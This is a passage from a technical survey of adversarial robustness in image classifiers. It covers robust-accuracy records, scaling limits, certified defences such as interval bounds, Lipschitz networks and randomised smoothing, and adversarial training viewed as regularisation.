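Theorists have tried to bound how far robust error on new images can exceed robust error on the training set. Earlier bounds that treated the weights as random variables assumed that they were independent. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, derives a bound that depends on the correlations between weights, and adds a penalty on those correlations to adversarial training. The penalty improved robustness in the paper's experiments, both alone and combined with other methods. The earlier bounds that *S2O* builds on multiply together the squared norms of all the layers. That product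 can be enormous for deep networks, so the theory is more useful for suggesting what to penalise than for predicting accuracy.

Overfitting need not be harmful in theory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer on images made of patches, one of which carries a signal μ that identifies the class while the rest are noise. The attacker can change each patch by up to τ. If the signal is strong enough, the network fits its training data almost perfectly and its robust error on new data is still at most

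exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and C is a constant. The guarantee weakens as τ approaches the length of the signal.

The size of the perturbation budget τ also changes what the network learns. With a small τ, training proceeds much as it would without attacks. With a moderate τ, the perturbations cancel the updates to the attention mechanism, which decides how much weight each patch gets. All patches then count about equally, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. With a larger τ, the error becomes large.

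These results assume that the dimension exceeds the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that square is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 values, so the results do not contradict those of Rice and colleagues.

### Synthetic data and the best results so far

If networks memorise a limited set of images, more images should help. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers added unlabelled photographs and then, from about 2021, as many as 50 million images from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite two 2023 records for accuracy under AutoAttack, 70.69% and 71.07%. In 2024 they reached 73.71% with 500 million training samples, using seven synthetic images for every real one.

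MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, has the highest figure in RobustBench. It modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their average. The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
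| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Synthetic data, WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the real improvement is larger than the table suggests.

No later model in the ranking has passed 75.28%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 98 of the ranking's CIFAR-10 models for this budget. MeanSparse was still first, and the newest entries dated from 2024. A better model could exist outside the ranking, but two years without a new entry suggest that progress on this benchmark has slowed or that researchers have moved to other problems.

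ImageNet is harder even though its usual perturbation budget is half as large. In 2020, the best network of Rice and colleagues had 37.3% robust accuracy under PGD. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel compared average 46.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.1% clean accuracy.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, which they measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted formulas such as

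loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the full formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the images.

The fit indicated that the earlier record holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computing budget, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

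The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The study's best model took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve to about a billion times more computation than any model in the study used. Two of the study's formulas gave similar values for E, but a new architecture or training method could follow a different curve.

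To find out what the remaining 10% consists of, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. If people also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

They classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning the images no longer fitted their original label. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, still gave it that label. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle.

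The figure of about 10% therefore describes human errors, whereas invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean versions of these images but still mislabelled about one in nine, so roughly a third of their errors would have occurred without any perturbation. These shares are rough because only three people took part, all from the team.

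Even so, the study shows that 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 images. On these images, the benchmark counts a network as wrong when it gives the label that people would give after the attack, as happened with the certified MNIST classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied. A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible goal, and a network that scored far above 90% would probably be insensitive to changes that people can see. Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that training attacks produce invalid images. These may harm training, because the network is trained to label a picture as a horse after the attack has turned it into something else.

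Most of the model's failures remain when the 727 invalid images are left out. Its robust accuracy rises only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The adjusted benchmark would also be hard to share across models, because the images come from an attack on one model. An attack on another would produce different images, which somebody would have to check again.

### Perturbations outside the training budget

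Adversarial training gives good robustness against the kind of perturbation used in training, but *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that this robustness is not guaranteed to extend to other kinds. Even within one norm, the protection can end abruptly. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 kept its accuracy at smaller budgets but lost it soon after the budget exceeded that value.

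The same network also seemed to resist L2 perturbations, with fairly good accuracy up to a length of 4.5, at which the changes can confuse a person. But Mądry and colleagues measured this with PGD, which relies on gradients, and the brightness thresholds in the first layer may mask those gradients, so the true robustness could be lower.

There is generally little reason to expect training under one norm to protect against attacks under another. The usual L2 budget allows large changes to single pixel values, which training within an L-infinity budget never includes. The objective extends to several norms by taking the inner maximum over the union of their budgets. In the simplest version, the trainer attacks each batch once per norm and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, so covering three norms roughly triples the computation needed for the attack.

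## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's label for a given image, so it covers unknown attacks as well as known ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate.

A network can resist attacks without being provably robust. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used PGD to train a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity perturbations of 2/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3%, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255 the figures were 41.6% and 0%. Because exact verification is slow, developers train networks in ways that make faster-to-compute bounds informative.

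### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation carries a range for each value through the network. With an L-infinity budget, each pixel's range is its original value plus or minus ε. If the inputs to a layer have ranges with centres c and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and thresholds b, its outputs have

centre = Wc + b and half-width = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to zero.

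Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the budget is 0.1. The hidden layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, then applies a ReLU to each. The output s is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog".

| Value | Centre | Half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
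| s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The computed range of s includes negative values, so there is no certificate. But the network is robust here, because x₁ cancels out of h₁ − h₂ and the true range of s is 0.1 to 0.5. s could reach −0.1 only if x₁ were 0.5 in one hidden unit and 0.7 in the other. With a budget of 0.05, every half-width halves, the lower end of the computed range rises to 0.1, and the certificate succeeds.

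Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, so a certificate takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. The slack in these bounds accumulates over many layers. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that the bounds can be weak for ordinary networks but become tight when the training loss includes them. The loss uses the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bound on every other label's score. The method suits L-infinity budgets, which allow each pixel to vary independently within its range.

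The price is accuracy, since training on the bounds discourages combinations of weights that would be useful but widen the ranges. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, pure interval training gives 67.5% clean accuracy. Tighter bounds seem the obvious remedy, but they usually train worse networks, apparently because they make the loss less smooth. Recent methods instead mix the interval loss with the loss under attack:

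loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

A verifier checks the finished network separately, so the guarantee holds even though the mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also replaced the correct label in the attack term with the probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean image. This raised clean accuracy at 2/255 to 79.2%. In a separate test, clean accuracy rose steadily as α decreased, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

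### Lipschitz-limited networks

An interval bound applies to the surroundings of one image, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change anywhere. If the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, the label cannot change within a distance of

R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise the second at the same time. With L = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the radius is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. The certificate needs only the scores from one ordinary forward pass.

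For ordinary networks such as AlexNet, the known bounds on the Lipschitz constant L are too large to guarantee a useful radius, so designers build each layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One way is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without changing its length.

A Lipschitz-limited network also needs large gaps between its scores, so the training loss penalises gaps too small for the desired radius. A large gap alone does not guarantee a large radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The gap in an ordinary ResNet-56 was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 of the image. The Lipschitz-limited network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

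Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes extra computation, and for years these networks remained small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion weights. Their optimiser updates each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices and occasionally corrects numerical error. They also replaced convolutions with an operation that shifts some channels by one position. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

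The limit on how fast scores can change also restricts accuracy, because two similar images from different classes cannot both have large gaps. It excludes standard attention layers too, because their output can change at an unlimited rate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Most of this work uses L2 because orthogonal matrices preserve Euclidean length. SortNet, an earlier architecture with a different design, provides certificates for L-infinity.

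### Randomised smoothing

Both methods so far restrict the network. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the labels that the classifier gives to noisy copies of an image. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies many such copies and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

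R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

changes the result, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In practice a finite sample only estimates these shares, so the defender uses a cautious lower limit for p_A and gets a slightly smaller radius.

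The proof identifies the classifier that would lose the most votes under a given perturbation. With two labels, this worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. If the perturbation has length r, the share of "cat" votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the winning label's vote share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, and one of length 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Since the real classifier could have this boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is in effect another Lipschitz limit, because Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

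These certificates take a lot of computation because they rely on sampling. Even when all the copies receive the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. The system in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies took about two minutes. Researchers typically keep the chance that a certificate is false below 0.1%.

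Smoothing lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise. More noise allows larger radii but hides more detail. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that an L-infinity guarantee of ε for every possible classifier requires noise of order ε√n in nearly every pixel value, where n is the number of values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√n is 1.74, which exceeds the full brightness range of 0 to 1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) notes that a method might avoid such limits by using more information about the classifier than its vote shares.

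### Removing the noise before the vote

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can recover much of the accuracy that smoothing loses. Carlini and colleagues passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model before giving it to an ordinary pretrained classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, including the diffusion model and pretrained classifier combined, so the certificate remains valid.

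"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" used a diffusion model to remove noise from each randomly noised copy of an image before classifying it. The model's noise setting was matched to σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, and the model ran for one step per copy instead of the hundreds normal for image generation. Using one step was faster and more accurate. The paper suggests that extra steps destroy information about the original picture, because each adds fresh noise and the model must guess the missing detail. Without any new training, certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 reached 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best. At a radius of 3, the method did worse than several earlier ones.

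Later diffusion methods improved on some of these results. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an increase in certified accuracy on ImageNet from 36.0% to 53.0% at a radius of 1.5. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the diffusion model as the classifier and certified over 70% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5.

More recent smoothing work has not clearly surpassed the leading diffusion methods. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, which is higher than any other method in its comparison but well below the DiffSmooth result. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading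 diffusion methods on ImageNet, but its certified accuracy is lower.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives the best results reported in 2026 comparisons for methods that do not use random sampling. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Certified | Clean | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | Intervals and a teacher (Melis and colleagues) |
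| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | Lipschitz limit (SortNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Lipschitz limit (Hu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Lipschitz limit (Hu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Lipschitz limit (Hu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Lipschitz limit (Hu and colleagues) |

Smoothing does much better at the larger radii. Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 1 in 2022, though with a pretrained classifier and thousands of passes per image. L-infinity certificates for ImageNet are far weaker. Even with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified only 14.1% of them at a radius of 1/255.

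On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 40.4%, compared with 75.28% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse. Much of this gap may come from the larger networks and synthetic data behind the MeanSparse result. Melis and colleagues compared two networks with the same seven-layer architecture. The adversarially trained network, which served as the teacher, had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and essentially no certificates. The network trained for certificates had 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so its proofs covered nearly every image it classified correctly under attack. But its clean accuracy was only 53.7%, compared with the teacher's 73.6%. The ImageNet certificates in L2 are not comparable with the L-infinity results for adversarial training.

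### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate can prove that a label is stable even when the label is wrong. If a network labels a cat "dog", the certificate guarantees only that nearby images also get the label "dog". Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but a high average certified radius can still be misleading. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is wrong about most images, yet no perturbation can change its label for the cats. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. They also found that training methods that improved this average made classifiers less robust on hard images.

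A certificate for one type of perturbation may give little protection against another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy was 21.0% under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, which can produce perturbations about twelve times as long in L2. Patches also need separate certificates, such as those in *CertMask* (2025), which cover any square patch up to a stated share of the image.

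Software can also issue false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a Lipschitz-based program, which had certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn that a common estimate of how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below. Stopping the calculation early therefore makes the estimated Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large.

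## How training against perturbations acts as regularisation

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against attacks, but it also acts as regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours some solutions over others in order to improve performance on new data. For linear models, a short formula shows which solutions adversarial training favours. For deep networks, the formula is only an approximation, and a poor one at the perturbation sizes used in benchmarks.

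### An exact formula for linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y, such as a measure of how far a disease has progressed, as a weighted sum w·x of the inputs. The residual r = y − w·x is the part of y that the model misses, and ordinary training minimises the average of r². In adversarial training, an attacker first adds a perturbation δ to the input, so the residual becomes r − w·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖*, where ε is the budget and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker does most damage by choosing the end of this range whose sign is opposite to that of r. The worst-case squared error is therefore

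max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|r| + ε‖w‖*)²

This identity is the starting point for Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. It replaces the search for a perturbation with a formula, and the resulting training problem is convex, so it has no separate local minima. Multiplying out the square gives

r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

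The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the weights, so they penalise large weights.

Statisticians have long added such penalties explicitly. The lasso minimises the average of r² plus λ‖w‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression uses the penalty λ‖w‖₂² instead, which shrinks the weights and spreads them over the inputs. Since L1 is the dual of L-infinity, training against L-infinity perturbations should resemble the lasso, and training against L2 perturbations should resemble ridge regression.

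With ε = 0.1, the single training example x = (2, 1), y = 2 shows the difference. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both predict exactly 2, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both. Since the residual is zero, the worst-case squared error is (ε‖w‖*)².

| Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | Worst-case error, L-infinity | Worst-case error, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
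| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.894 | 0.0144 | 0.0080 |

L-infinity training produces weights that ignore the second input. An L-infinity attacker can shift both inputs by the full 0.1, so the model does best when it relies only on the input that contributes most per unit of weight. L2 training produces weights that use both inputs, because an L2 attacker has to split one perturbation budget between them.

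Adversarial training differs from the lasso and ridge regression in the middle term, 2ε|r|·‖w‖*, where the residual multiplies the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this difference disappears when every outcome is positive, the inputs average zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome. Every residual is then positive or zero, and the inputs' contributions cancel in the average, so the average residual equals the average outcome whatever the weights are. The middle term therefore averages to a constant multiple of ‖w‖*, and L-infinity training gives the lasso solution for some λ, though no simple formula converts ε into λ. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate but needs fewer conditions.

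*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) shows this resemblance in linear models that predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements such as age, blood pressure and body mass index. As the perturbation budget grew, L-infinity training set weights to zero much as the lasso did. L2 training followed ridge regression at first, but at a budget of about 0.3 all its weights dropped to zero, whereas ridge regression only shrank them gradually.

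### Exact fits below a threshold

When a model has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training then returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm if the budget is no larger than a threshold, which they show how to compute. Above the threshold, that fit is no longer optimal. The theorem requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

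The example with one data point shows why there is a threshold. Minimising the worst-case error means minimising |r| + ε‖w‖*. The smallest increase in weight that raises the prediction by one unit is 1/‖x‖, with ‖x‖ measured in the attacker's norm, and this adds ε/‖x‖ to the second term. If ε is less than ‖x‖, the second term grows by less than the residual shrinks, so training continues until the fit is exact. If ε is greater than ‖x‖, any weight adds more to the second term than it removes from the residual, so the best weights are all zero. The threshold for x = (2, 1) is therefore 2 for L-infinity and √5, or about 2.24, for L2.

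Ridge regression has no such threshold. With λ = 1 it gives the weights (0.67, 0.33) and predicts 1.67 instead of 2, and it approaches an exact fit only as λ approaches zero. Ribeiro and colleagues ran simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs. The training error of the lasso and ridge regression fell smoothly as they weakened the penalty, but the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted budget.

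Below the threshold, an adversarially trained model still fits the noise in its training data, and the training only selects one of the exact fits. Theorists have studied smallest-norm fits closely because they are a simple case in which a model can reproduce noisy training data and still predict new data well. The theorem connects that research to robustness by showing that these fits also solve an adversarial training problem.

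However, these fits are robust only to perturbations measured in the matching norm. Under L-infinity perturbations, the bound on the smallest-L2 fit's extra error grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Adding inputs can therefore make a model more robust to one type of perturbation and less robust to another.

A similar identity holds for linear classifiers, with labels of +1 and −1. The attacker lowers the score for the correct label by ε‖w‖*, so training minimises

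loss(y·(w·x) − ε‖w‖*)

where the loss falls as its argument rises. The penalty is again inside the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, describe this as moving the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay, which can also straighten a tilted boundary, rescales the loss.

### Penalties on the input gradient

For a deep network, the input gradient ∇L takes the place of w, and the worst small perturbation raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖*. If half of each training batch is clean and the other half is attacked, the average loss is approximately

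L(x, y) + (ε/2)·‖∇L‖*

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training on single sign steps amounts to penalising the L1 norm of the gradient, and training on L2 steps to penalising its L2 norm. The first-order contributions of random noise cancel on average, so training on it leaves only a smaller penalty that depends on the square of the noise level.

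Penalties on the input gradient predate adversarial training by more than twenty years. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted a network that would do better on new data, and reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. Their method takes two backward passes. The first computes the gradient with respect to the input, and the second computes how the weights should change to make that gradient smaller. They reported significant improvements on several test sets, and the penalty also led to smaller weights. Their argument did not involve attackers, but *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) later used the same idea as a defence, penalising the squared dual norm of the gradient.

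To test this equivalence, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. They attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. After they put the strengths on a common scale, all the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. A network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method.

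The choice of norm mattered much less here than in linear regression. Penalising the L1 norm of the gradient also reduced its L2 norm, and vice versa, because the two stayed almost proportional across the trained networks. This would happen if the gradient's entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. For these tiny perturbations, protection against one kind of attack therefore seemed to carry over to the other.

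Another experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information. With ordinary training, vulnerability grew with the square root of the number of pixel values. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, as if the network had first shrunk the pictures back to their original size. This training acted as a penalty on sensitivity to detail that could not help with the task.

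But a penalty applied at the training images does not control the gradient everywhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Robust overfitting shows a similar gap between training and test images.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) penalises both the average gradient norm and the largest. Single-step adversarial training approximates the penalty on the average. The largest gradient norm over all possible inputs is the Lipschitz constant, which the paper estimates from the largest value in each training batch. This estimate can be far too low, since the steepest point may lie between or beyond the training images.

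On CIFAR-10, a mild penalty on the average gradient size raised the median L2 distance to an adversarial example from 0.09 to 0.30 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Strengthening this penalty and adding one on the largest gradient raised the distance to 0.48. Attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 still gave this last network an error rate of 91.6%, compared with 54.2% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A perturbation within that budget can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, several times the median distance of 0.48 that the penalties achieved.

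### Where the linear approximation fails

The gradient changes with distance from the image, and the loss can rise much faster than the penalty assumes. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by comparing single-step and many-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, before and after 20 epochs of further training on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

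| Attack | Ordinary network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

A single attack step failed to fool the ordinary network on 38% of the images, although twenty steps succeeded on nearly all of them. After adversarial fine-tuning, a single step was almost as effective as twenty. The training had made the loss surface much less curved, so the linear approximation describes the network better than it did before.

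A gradient penalty can add little robustness when the loss is curved. Suppose that a perturbation of length s along one direction raises the loss by gs + ½νs², where g is the slope at the image and ν is the curvature, and that the label changes once the loss has risen by 1. With g = 1, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 if ν = 0, but only 0.5 if ν = 4. If a penalty cuts the slope to 0.1, the linear estimate of the required length rises from 1 to 10, but with ν = 4 the true length rises only from 0.5 to 0.68.

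Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore penalised curvature directly, with the term

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is a direction of length 1 and h is a short distance. This measures how much the gradient changes over a small step. A finite step is necessary because a ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so the curvature of its scores at almost every single point is zero. Penalising every direction would take too much computation, so they used only the direction of the gradient's sign, since the loss tends to curve most along the gradient.

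They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty and never trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, a wide network reached 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. A smaller ResNet-18 reached 36.3%, compared with 43.7%. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues. Longer PGD runs lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack fooled it less often than PGD did, so the penalty had probably not just masked the gradient. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might have found more adversarial examples.

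Reducing curvature therefore reproduces most of the effect of adversarial training, which is good evidence that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

This result can be reconciled with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a linear function is fragile only if its gradient has a large dual norm. A robust network needs a small gradient at the image and low curvature around it, so that the gradient stays small throughout the perturbation budget. When single-step training leads to catastrophic overfitting, the network loses this low curvature.

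### From stability to a bound on test error

Drucker and Le Cun's reasoning suggests that a model whose output changes little around its training examples should also do well on new ones. Xu and Mannor (2012), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. Divide the set of all possible labelled examples into K cells. Suppose that whenever a new example falls in the same cell as a training example, the model's losses on the two differ by at most a. With n training examples, the gap between the average loss on new data and the average training loss is then, with high probability, at most of the order of

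a + √(K/n)

The first term accounts for differences in loss within a cell. The second accounts for the possibility that the training set has too many examples from some cells and too few from others, which matters less as n grows.

Robustness to perturbations improves the bound by allowing larger cells. If a network's loss barely changes within a distance ε of each training image, the cells can be about ε wide while a remains small. A larger margin allows wider cells, so fewer are needed. For the same gap between the top two scores, a smaller Lipschitz constant guarantees a larger margin, so it also improves the bound. The theory therefore predicts that training against perturbations should help on ordinary test data.

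The bound requires too many cells to be useful for images. Dividing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into intervals 8/255 wide takes 32 intervals per value, which gives 32³⁰⁷² cells, a number with more than 4,600 digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Real photographs fill only a small part of this space, but even a set with 20 dimensions, close to one estimate by Salvatore and colleagues for natural images of a single class, would need about 32²⁰, or 10³⁰, cells. The resulting bound on the error rate is far above 100%, so it rules out no possible error rate. The research blog post *how to generalize algorithmically* (2018) praises the framework but calls the result "a pretty weak bound" in any situation of interest.

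Later work has improved the second term. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) derives bounds that depend on the training data actually drawn. According to *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), this was significant progress on the uncertainty term but left the role of the robustness term unchanged.

Bounds based on Lipschitz constants have a further weakness in deep networks. The usual estimate, a product over the layers, ignores the effect of the activation functions between them. Finlay and colleagues note that the resulting error can grow exponentially with depth. They avoided this by proving a result that does not depend on the number of layers. As the training set grows, the function that minimises the loss plus a Lipschitz penalty converges, on the set where the data lie, to the function that would be best with unlimited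 data. Their bound on the squared difference shrinks like

(log n / n)^(1/(m+2))

where m is the dimension of that set. With m = 20, halving the bound takes roughly 2²², or four million, times as many images. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best of all possible functions, which gradient descent on a real network need not do.

These theorems also cannot show that a model must be adversarially robust to generalise. Xu and Mannor proved that a weak form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but this concerns the loss on typical new samples, not the worst perturbation of each image. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks generalise well although they have no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. The bounds give a reason to expect that stability helps to some extent, but only experiments can show how much.

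### Kernel models that set their own strength

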